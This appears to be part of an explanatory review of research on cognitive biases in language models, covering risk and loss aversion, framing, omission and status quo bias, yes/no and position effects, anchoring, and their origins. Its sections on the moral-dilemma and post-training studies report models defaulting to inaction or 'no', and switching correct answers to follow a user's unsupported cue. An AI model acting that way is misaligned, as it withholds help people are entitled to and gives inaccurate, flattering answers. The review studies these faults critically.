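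*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies. It offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (imaginary points in a game) and a sure number of tokens, and found the sure amount at which the model stopped gambling. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 stopped at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The sure amounts went up one token at a time, so a model that gambles against 9 but accepts 10 scores about 9.5. GPT-5.6 was therefore almost exactly risk neutral, meaning that it chose based only on the average payoff.

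Rewording the problem or swapping the order of the options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, and one change of format moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens. None of these gambles involved a loss, so they measure caution about risk, not loss aversion (lambda).

Risk neutrality also has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% lower to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less at the smaller stake and 24% less at the larger one. Whether a model can calculate before answering may matter too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made 12 models choose between investments by producing a single token, and all 12 were risk averse. Moving an option to another position,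 or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

### When a human-like preference is an error

Refusing the $6 bet can make sense for a person if losing $5 would upset her more than winning $6 would please her. A model has no comparable reason to refuse. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that models can't currently use money to buy themselves computing power and don't need money to keep running.

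However, it is hard to say what mistake the model makes by refusing. Expected utility is a guide to pursuing what the chooser values, and a model that has no use for money loses nothing by turning it down. Buchanan and Foster argue that when aims such as safety and profit conflict, a choice can be correct only relative to someone's preferences. A single cautious choice on nobody's behalf is therefore not clearly an error. Switching choices across the 1979 pair is different because it violates invariance whatever the chooser values.

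This changes when a model acts for a client, who does have money to lose. The trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Marks and Vollberg warn that an agent that simply maximises average returns will take risks that some users find unacceptable. But an agent with a lambda of 2 would also serve a client badly if she didn't mind small losses. Whether a choice is right therefore depends on what the client wants.

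Even an agent that copied its client's lambda exactly could make choices she wouldn't want. Suppose her lambda is 1.5 and the agent is offered the $6 bet 100 times. If it judges each bet separately, it refuses all of them. Together, though, the 100 bets gain $50 on average, with only about an 18% chance of an overall loss. The client would accept the whole series, since the average outcome remains strongly positive even when losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. An agent that makes many small decisions therefore has to apply the client's preferences to their combined outcome.

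Some models choose differently for a person than for themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues had models play the token game for themselves, for a human and for another AI, estimating what the human or the other AI would prefer. Kimi K3 stopped gambling at 9.60 tokens for itself but at 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 stopped at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 9.50 in every case. Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. This fits how people usually behave, but a guess about the typical person may be wrong for a particular client.

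Details about the client can justify caution without loss aversion. In another of their tests, a manager of teachers' pensions chose between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one that would return either 12% or 2% with equal probability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to risk neutral in the other scenarios, were strongly risk averse here. So was Claude Opus 5, which explained in one answer that pension promises are largely fixed, so a shortfall would do more harm than a surplus would do good. If that is true of the fund, accepting a lower average return is good advice, not a bias.

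According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), models giving financial advice rely mainly on how much risk clients say they will tolerate and largely neglect how much they can afford, which depends on their savings and on when they will need the money. When the client gives no guidance, the model uses a default level of risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) describes a cautious default for Llama, a moderately risky one for Gemini and a fairly aggressive one for GPT, so clients with identical finances could get different advice depending on which model they used. Developers can change these defaults. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

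### Choices learned from experience

In the choices so far, the chooser could read the odds. According to prospect theory, people in that position give too much weight to rare events. But people often have to learn the odds from experience, and then they tend to give rare events too little weight.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested whether models do the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose 100 times between options A and B without knowing the odds. After each choice, they learned what both options had paid.

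In two tasks, people and language models chose between options A and B as if rare outcomes hardly mattered. In the first, A always gave zero points, while B gained 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10, for an average of −0.1. People chose B 71% of the time, and the models chose it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented earlier rounds. The second task reversed the signs, so B usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10, which made it the better option on average. People chose it 28% of the time, and the models between 14% and 49%.

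People and the models reacted quite differently from round to round. After losing 10 points on B, the models tended to avoid it for one round and then return to it. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and then gradually became more wary, as if another loss were due. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the outcomes. People, but not the models, also tended to switch after any surprise, even a pleasant one. In the second task, people switched away from B 67% of the time after winning 10 points on it, compared with 48% after losing 1 point.

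The simple rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the last round explains much of what the models did. In the first task, B pays more in nine rounds out of ten, so the rule picks B about 90% of the time. A model following it would appear to underestimate the rare loss, even though the rule doesn't involve estimating probabilities. On average across the tasks, the rule matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. The models relied on recent outcomes even when each prompt listed every earlier round, enough to work out the averages.

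The models therefore resemble people in the direction of the bias but not in how recent events change it. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also cautions that when models and people make the same choices, this does not show that they share a mechanism. A company that used either model to simulate its customers might correctly predict that most would keep using a risky product, but wrongly predict when they would stop after a bad experience.

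GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small models even in 2024, and other models learn differently. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models from five families or versions repeatedly drew from four decks of cards with unknown payoffs. They learned to favor the better decks faster than people did and chose more consistently. Ge and colleagues gave models a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes instead of the odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose the option with the higher average, while the conversational models moved much further from it. These models received no feedback on their own choices, so the results don't show how they would react from one round to the next.

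## Where models exaggerate, reverse or depart from the human pattern

Two large surveys have tested models for more biases than framing and loss aversion. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 30,000 paired tests covering 30 biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases. Both surveys found some bias in every model. Neither gave its questions to people, so they can't show whether models are more or less biased than people.

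### What a bias score measures

Malberg and colleagues cast each model as a manager, for example one setting an advertising budget or deciding whether to continue a clinical trial. The model answered both versions of each test on a numerical scale. In most tests, the score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that chose 6 with the trigger and 3 without it would score 3/6, or 0.5. A positive score means the answer shifted in the human direction, and a negative score means it shifted the other way.

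The researchers also scored a program that picked its answers at random. Its average score was about 0 because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. But the average size of its scores, ignoring the sign, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the 20 models. Judging bias by the size of the scores alone would therefore make random guessing look like the most biased method. A low score doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since one of the lowest belonged to Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that failed to choose an option in a third of its tests.

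Knipper and colleagues used a simpler measure, the percentage of answers that fit a bias. It ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, another tiny model. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would give the same answers by chance, or with no trigger in the question. In one example, people start laughing as you enter a room, and the model says whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random guesses would be counted as biased 67% of the time. Another example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as a framing error, and random guessing would lead to that choice half the time. Qwen's 57.3% might therefore reflect little more than guessing.

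A paired-prompt test would help settle this. Suppose a model picks the worse surgeon in 50 of 100 runs. If it still does so in 45 of 100 runs when the question gives both mortality rates (11% and 17%), the framing accounts for only about 5 of the errors. If it does so in 2, the framing accounts for nearly all of them.

Scores for the same bias can also differ greatly between tests. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer to about 19% of these framing questions, but its choices shifted by 62 percentage points in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios. The surgeon question has a right answer, found by subtraction, whereas both options in the outbreak problem are defensible, so wording can affect the choice more. Some answers scored as biased, such as taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, also aren't clearly errors.

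### Stronger than in people

Omission bias is a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000 even though the disease it prevents kills 10. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and models by giving both the same dilemmas.

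The first study compared 285 American participants with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, and the other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule. Reluctance to break rules therefore cannot be the only explanation.

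The difference is starker in the group dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

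Part of that gap could come from the particular stories, but the models' omission bias persisted in a second study that reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. (The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants, and Dolan reports 474.) A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models showed omission bias there too, but people did not.

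Whether omission bias is an error depends on the case. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds that view can refuse to act without being inconsistent. But that view does little to justify inaction in the group dilemmas, where acting often just means helping somebody.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, report exaggerated biases in business decisions. They had GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model play a stock-ordering game that researchers have long used with people. The player orders goods before knowing the demand, and unsold goods are worthless. If each unit costs c and sells for p, another unit is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling is above c/p. The best order is therefore the quantity q* for which

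probability that demand is at most q* = (p − c)/p

In the main version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300 and the price was 12. At a cost of 3, the right side is 0.75, so the best order is about 225. At a cost of 9, the right side is 0.25, so the best order is about 75.

| Average order | Best | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 3 | 225 | 177 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
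| Cost of 9 | 75 | 134 | 175 | 169 | 158 |

People order too close to the middle of the range. At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and people ordered 59 too many, so Liu and colleagues describe its bias as 70% stronger than people's. But at the lower cost, GPT-4 was slightly closer to the best order than people were. Its average orders at the two costs were also nearly equal, and both were above the middle. GPT-4 seems to have largely ignored the cost, while people adjusted to it too little.

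The study also reports exaggerated demand chasing, which means moving the next order towards the latest demand even though each round's demand is independent of the last. After the largest quarter of misses, GPT-4 moved its order towards the latest demand 86% or 93% of the time, depending on which cost it faced first. People did so 17% or 38% of the time. But people usually left their order unchanged, whereas GPT-4 almost always changed it. Among people who started with the low cost and did change their order, 91% moved it towards the latest demand, about the same share as for GPT-4.

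This result also needs to be compared with chance. If demand was far above the last order, that order was probably low, so even a random new order would probably be higher. A player who picked every order at random between 1 and 300 would move towards the latest demand after about 83% of the largest misses. The models' orders varied less than that, so their baseline would be lower, but the study doesn't include that calculation. The models clearly revised their orders more often than people did, but it is less certain how much of this was a reaction to demand.

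These models are also old, and even they did much better in a version where the prompt supplied the formula. With demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best order, and GPT-4's were within 15.

### Status quo bias in both directions

In 1988, Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported status quo bias, a preference for the current arrangement, in experiments with 486 students. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes a recent replication in which the bias appeared in three of four scenarios.

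Studies of status quo bias in models have found opposite results. In the tests by Malberg and colleagues, it was one of only two biases with a strongly negative average, meaning the models preferred change. (The other was the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.) A study of admissions decisions, covered in the section on fairness, also found a reversal. But *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments with 24 simulated decision-makers and found the human pattern. They chose among four ways to divide a safety budget, and each version of the problem described a different one as the status quo. Every model favoured the status quo, though GPT-4o did so less than the others. GPT-4o had leaned towards change in Malberg and colleagues' tests, so the choice of models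 can't fully explain the conflict.

The prompts are a more likely cause, because describing an option as the status quo might push a model towards either change or staying. Business writers often use the term disapprovingly, as when they urge managers to challenge the status quo, and this might push a model towards change. The description might also favour staying, because it can mark a default that takes effect if nobody acts and avoids the cost of switching. It can also imply an endorsement, since somebody presumably had a reason for choosing the current arrangement. A prompt that asks a manager to make a decision may also hint that the current arrangement isn't working.

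Malberg and colleagues moved the "status quo" label between the options, which prevents the merits of a particular option from deciding the result but doesn't show which of the label's meanings influenced the model. A prompt could remove some of those meanings by stating that a lottery picked the current budget, that switching is free, and that the manager must sign a form either way. The current budget would then be neither endorsed nor a default. If the model still favoured or avoided it, the likely reason would be the label or the mere fact that the budget was current.

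Status quo bias is also easy to confuse with omission bias, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. *CogBias* (2026) points out that psychologists have separated the two in experiments on people. If a hospital will change its supplier on Monday unless the manager signs a form, status quo bias favours signing and omission bias favours doing nothing. Some of the dilemmas used by Cheung and colleagues don't separate them. For example, when models advised against legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, they were both avoiding action and keeping the current law.

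### Yes, no and the order of the options

Cheung and colleagues also found that reversing a yes-or-no question changed models' decisions much more than people's. For example, a model might say no when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and no again when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. With the Reddit dilemmas, 404 Media reports, reversing the question produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. Most of the models leaned towards "no", although GPT-4o was an exception according to the preprint.

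People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of content. This habit, known as acquiescence bias, shifts answers by around 10%. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for it in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, by rewording questions about legal texts. Braun concludes that, in English, models instead lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

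The published counts instead point to a bias toward "yes" in four models. A consistent model should give opposite answers when asked whether it agrees and whether it disagrees that a clause is valid, so it should say "yes" exactly once per question. On 3,394 English questions, Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" 2,279 times to the "agree" wording and 2,004 times to the "disagree" wording, for a total of 4,283. It must therefore have said "yes" to both wordings of at least 889 questions. Three of the other models also said "yes" too often, while GPT-4o was close to balanced.

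On these questions, most of the models look more like people with acquiescence bias than like models with a bias towards "no". Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often the models answered "no" to the "disagree" wording with how often they chose the second option in a neutral version. But "no" to the "disagree" wording corresponds to the first option.

Reversing a question can't show which feature of the answer attracts a model. "Yes" is a word, it usually comes before "no" in the list of permitted answers, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these features in more than 1.3 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. Each model said whether it approved or opposed a course of action, with "yes" listed first in some prompts and "no" in others. Let d₁ be the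 pull towards "yes" when it comes first and d₂ the pull when it comes second, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then:

pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2

pull of the first position = (d₁ − d₂)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was −0.49. The word "yes" therefore had a pull of −0.70 and the first position a pull of −0.21, so the model avoided both. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether the model also preferred affirming or rejecting, and found no clear preference.

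GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, showed the opposite pattern when it answered without reasoning. When the answers were yes and no, reversing the question revealed almost no bias (−0.08), so Luna would have passed the usual test. When the answers were labelled A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the yes/no version.

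Every model in Huang's study had at least one such bias in every reasoning setting, though the biases were all small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Despite these biases, the models seem to have fairly stable opinions. When they stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the classifications closely followed their numerical ratings of the same options, with a median correlation of 0.87.

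A model's choice can also depend on how the options are labelled. Takemoto asked models what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail, labelled the choices "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that most models share human preferences such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study with Llama 2 7B but changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

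A model that always chose the same label appeared to have moral preferences because the scenarios were unbalanced. Choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more lives in 75% of them. It would have seemed to favour pets over people about as often.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested larger models. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, still changed about 20% of its choices when letters replaced the case numbers. It gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios. This test is demanding, since a model with a 10% chance of switching at each of the 15 changes would pass it only about 21% of the time.

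The stakes also made a difference. The 70B model's answers changed in 16% of cases on average when the choice was between people and pets, compared with 70% when it was between men and women. If a model scores two options almost equally, a slight bias toward one label is enough to decide the answer. Position effects are therefore likely to be largest where the model has no strong preference, which may be where a user most wants advice.

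### Faults without a human name

Researchers who start from a list of human biases may overlook faults in models that no psychologist has named. Malberg and colleagues chose the 30 biases they tested from a chart of 188 human biases, mostly by counting how many management publications mentioned each one. That count reflects what matters in people. They also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, a sensible precaution that stops position effects from distorting the averages but also keeps those effects out of the results.

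The name of a human bias can also be a poor description of a model's error. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that ratings dropped when prompts included an earlier score. In ordinary anchoring, a lower earlier score should usually pull the rating down further. But GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5 points with no earlier score and about 4.4 on average with one. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a different text, raising the earlier score by a point raised the new one by about 0.27. In at least some cases, then, the presence of an earlier evaluation seems to matter more than the score in it.

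The effect can defeat the purpose of a second opinion. Including the earlier scores lowered the pass rate by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 points for GPT-4.1, even though those scores were random and always below the pass mark of 4. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. A company using GPT-4.1 to catch the first model's mistakes would lose about half of the corrections if it showed GPT-4.1 the earlier answers.

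Human biases are a good starting point because they come with ready-made tests. Psychologists have already worked out the right answer, or which versions of a question should get the same answer, and have often measured how people respond. These tests can also reveal faults that aren't among the known human biases. Cheung and colleagues found the yes-no bias because they reworded the dilemmas they were using to compare moral decisions in models and people. Without the human results, they could not have known that the bias was unusual.

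That makes the list a good place to start, but tests designed for people vary only what is likely to sway people. Huang found Luna's tendency to affirm the question only after replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels. Oh and Demberg also cite research in which typos and scrambled letters, which people read past, significantly changed models' answers. Testers can easily add such changes to almost any existing experiment.

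## Where the patterns come from

The obvious explanation for a language model's human-like errors is that it learned them from its training text, most of which people wrote. Post-training might also create or strengthen the errors, or they might result from reading text in order. A model also has to draw on whatever its prompt contains, and the errors could be a side effect of this useful behavior. Researchers can test a prediction from each explanation.

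| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying human text | Models lean in the same direction as people, and lean further when they have read about stronger biases |
| Post-training | A bias changes when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant |
| Reading in order | Every model that reads from start to finish favours some positions, however developers train it |
| General cue-following | Many different hints affect the answer through the same inner parts, whether or not the hints are any good |

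### Copying human text

In Kraishan's tests, gain and loss wording moved the choices of all seven models in the opposite direction from people's, by about a third of the answer scale on average. A model that simply copied people would never show this reversal. The reversal may depend on the task, since only five problems tested framing and all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios moved in the human direction.

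In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih tested their suspicion that models copy reported human behaviour even when the reports give them no good reason to. They described what people do in a prompt, then asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B (an open model from Alibaba) to make their own choices.

Two of the experiments used invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In the first, some prompts said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a real liking for Tenits because people gave up a unit to get them. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a coin flip that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the simulated choosers took it only if it was in the currency people liked. When it was 5, 17% did, so the models followed people's preferences less often when that meant giving up more money.

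The second experiment swapped the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take 12 units over 11 of equal value, so this choice doesn't show which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's written answers always treated the choice as a sign of preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but the prompt encouraged it by stating that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently" and presenting the choices as examples. A trusting reader might well conclude that people liked Tenits.

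Another experiment described a fictional study in which people could accept or refuse coin flips that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version, about 60% of people refused to risk $5. GPT-4o's lambda (the weight of losses relative to gains) was then 1.26 if the study had 10,583 participants and 1.22 if it had 43. In another version, most people accepted that bet, and GPT-4o's lambda was 1.07 for both sizes. Qwen's lambda varied much more, between about 0.93 and 1.74, but the number of participants barely affected it either. The number should have mattered, because with 43 participants the 95% confidence interval for the share who refused in the first version runs from roughly 45% to 75%, so the small study couldn't establish that most people would refuse.

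The last experiment used real papers on loss aversion. With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09. It was 1.79 after the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after the abstract of a review that reported almost none. The full papers produced a smaller difference, 1.52 against 1.08. Qwen's lambda hardly changed, at 1.17 and 1.05 after the two abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers on a bias could become self-fulfilling prophecies, because models adopt the bias even from papers that describe it as a bias.

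Instruction-following could explain much of this result. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model that had just read that losses weigh about twice as much as gains had little else to base its answer on.

The experiments also changed only the prompt, while the copying explanation is about training. A paper in the prompt is the main thing the model has to work with, but in the training text it is one document among many millions. The result with no paper in the prompt is better evidence about training, and it counts against simple copying. GPT-4o has presumably learned from many accounts of loss aversion, including the standard estimate of 2.25, yet its lambda was only 1.09. If it absorbed the published bias during pretraining, later training must have removed most of it.

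### What post-training changes

Early evidence suggested that post-training adds biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itay Itzhak and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions. It scored each bias as the change in the share of answers favouring a target option when the trigger for that bias was present. In T5, an open Google model, instruction tuning raised the score for attraction to sure outcomes from 0.09 to 0.17. The score for belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) rose from −0.03 to 0.50 on valid arguments.

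Instruction tuning had a different effect on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports that OLMo's belief bias rose from 0 to 0.53 on invalid arguments but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 on valid ones, and that the model developed a slight tendency to avoid sure outcomes. The two models differed in both their pretraining and the instructions they were tuned on, so either difference could explain the contrast.

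To separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, Itzhak and colleagues tuned T5 on OLMo's instruction data and OLMo on T5's, and also tuned each model on its own. They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds, then scored the models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

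Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but their results support only the weaker claim that pretraining matters more than the choice of instructions. The silhouette score of 0.104 is close to zero, and the average distance between two bias profiles was only about 11% smaller within a pretraining group than between groups. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so models in the same group shared more than their pretraining data.

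The swap covered only instruction tuning. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one kind of error through the later stages of post-training in two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They asked multiple-choice questions and added a cue that pointed to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. Like numerical anchors, these cues pull answers towards something the prompt mentions. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, often followed a suggestion even when the user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong.

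An earlier paper from the same group, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), reported that pretrained models almost never follow such cues, which would make post-training the cause. Gupta and colleagues now explain that this kind of comparison can mislead because most pretrained models do badly on questions laid out as a chat, so they give few correct answers that a cue could change. When the questions were in plain text, most pretrained models followed cues often, and post-training significantly reduced this in four of six models.

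Even so, post-training affects when models follow cues. Gupta and colleagues trained a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users, none containing a cue. The model then followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Cue-following in a chatbot can therefore be a side effect of learning to act as an assistant, even if no training example rewards agreement.

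The last stage of training for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. This is surprising because developers use similar training to produce reasoning models, and gain and loss wording has little effect on those models in simple gambles. The difference may be that Gupta and colleagues mostly measured immediate answers. When Tulu 3 8B reasoned first, it followed the cue on 10% of arithmetic questions instead of 84%. On knowledge questions the rate fell less, from 92% to 64%, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model is unsure of.

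Post-training doesn't affect numerical anchoring uniformly either. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine before 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, a low number in that sentence pulled the average estimate down by 11% of the answer range and a high number pulled it up by 13%. After instruction tuning, these shifts grew to 14% and 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning strengthened the pull of low numbers and weakened the pull of high ones.

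How strongly a model favours its answer also matters, whether or not the answer is right. Owusu and colleagues report that an earlier study, by Owusu and Feldman (2026), found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Low confidence may only be a sign of susceptibility, though, not its cause. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, low confidence helped predict which answers a cue would change, but artificially raising a model's confidence didn't reliably protect its answers.

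Kraishan suggests that post-training could also explain reversed biases, because training models to give "rational" answers might make them overcorrect. On the loss-aversion problems, for example, the models chose much like someone who cared only about the average payoff. Kraishan didn't test any pretrained models, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Reading in order

Training cannot remove a bias that follows from the way a model processes text. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that position effects and anchoring are such biases. Their argument is about attention, the operation that lets a model draw on other tokens while it processes each one. They assume that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, that at least one token gives some weight to an earlier token, and that the output depends on where the tokens are as well as what they are. Standard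 chatbots meet all three conditions.

Wu and colleagues derive from these premises that, for every such model, reordering the tokens of some input can change the probability of some output. The theorem doesn't establish their claim of an unavoidable bias towards whatever comes first, because the change could be tiny or could favour the last item. Some reorderings also ought to change the output. A model satisfies the theorem just by distinguishing "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The premise that output depends on position also comes close to assuming the conclusion.

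The claim that early items have an advantage rests on a separate lemma that earlier tokens always receive more total attention because more tokens come after them. This is true if every token spreads its attention evenly, but the premises don't require that. In a text of three tokens, the first can attend only to itself. Suppose the second gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The totals received are 1.15, 1.80 and 0.05, so the second token receives the most. The first token always receives at least as much as the last, but total attention is a poor measure of influence on the answer, which can depend heavily on the last few words of a prompt.

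Wu and colleagues' theorem on anchoring has similar problems. According to the theorem, the answer must carry some information about any number that came before the question. But the proof doesn't rule out that later steps in a model could cancel the number's effect. An estimate could also carry information about the anchor by moving away from it. The researchers put the minimum for a typical model at roughly 3.2 nats, a unit of information. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can't be a minimum in an experiment with one high and one low anchor, where the answer can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.69, nats about the anchor.

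Their third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Ten options have 3,628,800 orders, so this quickly becomes impractical as options are added. With two options it takes only two runs, and the theorem doesn't show that other methods must take as much computation.

The paper's experiments provide some support for an early advantage. Wu and colleagues placed an anchor in one of eight positions in a short text and tested 12 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Earlier anchors had a stronger effect on average. People also showed stronger anchoring when the anchor came before the background information rather than after it. The paper reports this difference as 0.52 standard deviations, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the means and standard deviations it reports imply about 0.79.

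Models that reason at length still satisfy the theorems' premises, because each token they write can draw only on earlier tokens. But the whole prompt comes before the reasoning, so the first reasoning token can draw on the last option as easily as on the first. The model can also write the options out again in another order. Repeating the prompt has a similar effect, because every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. The theorems allow a small order effect to remain in both cases, but they don't imply a large one.

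Position effects in real models also vary more than a fixed advantage for early items would suggest. GPT-3.5 favoured the first of two texts, whereas in Huang's study Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned against the first of two permitted answers. All the biases Huang measured were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Reading in order makes position effects possible, and training seems to determine their direction and size. Reading in order also doesn't explain framing effects in which only the wording changes.

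### Following a cue through a model

Researchers can also try to trace how a cue affects the answer. The least invasive way is to vary parts of the prompt and measure how much each part contributes. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) divided anchoring questions into four parts, one of which was the anchor, then removed parts in every combination and calculated the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution is the average change in an answer's log probability when the anchor is added to a combination of the other parts.

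The six models in this study, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, were small and old by current standards. Higher anchors usually raised their estimates. For the original question about African countries, changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised Llama 2's average estimate by about 63 points, more than the difference between the anchors. Valencia-Clavijo left this question out of the overall scores, suspecting that the model had seen the experiment in training.

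The calculated contributions sometimes changed in the opposite direction from the estimates. In GPT-Neo, a very small model, higher anchors raised the estimates, but the anchor's contribution was usually smaller when the anchor was high. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the contribution is averaged over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that made high answers more likely and low answers less likely could have an average contribution of zero. The method also shows only which part of the prompt mattered, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about what happened inside the models.

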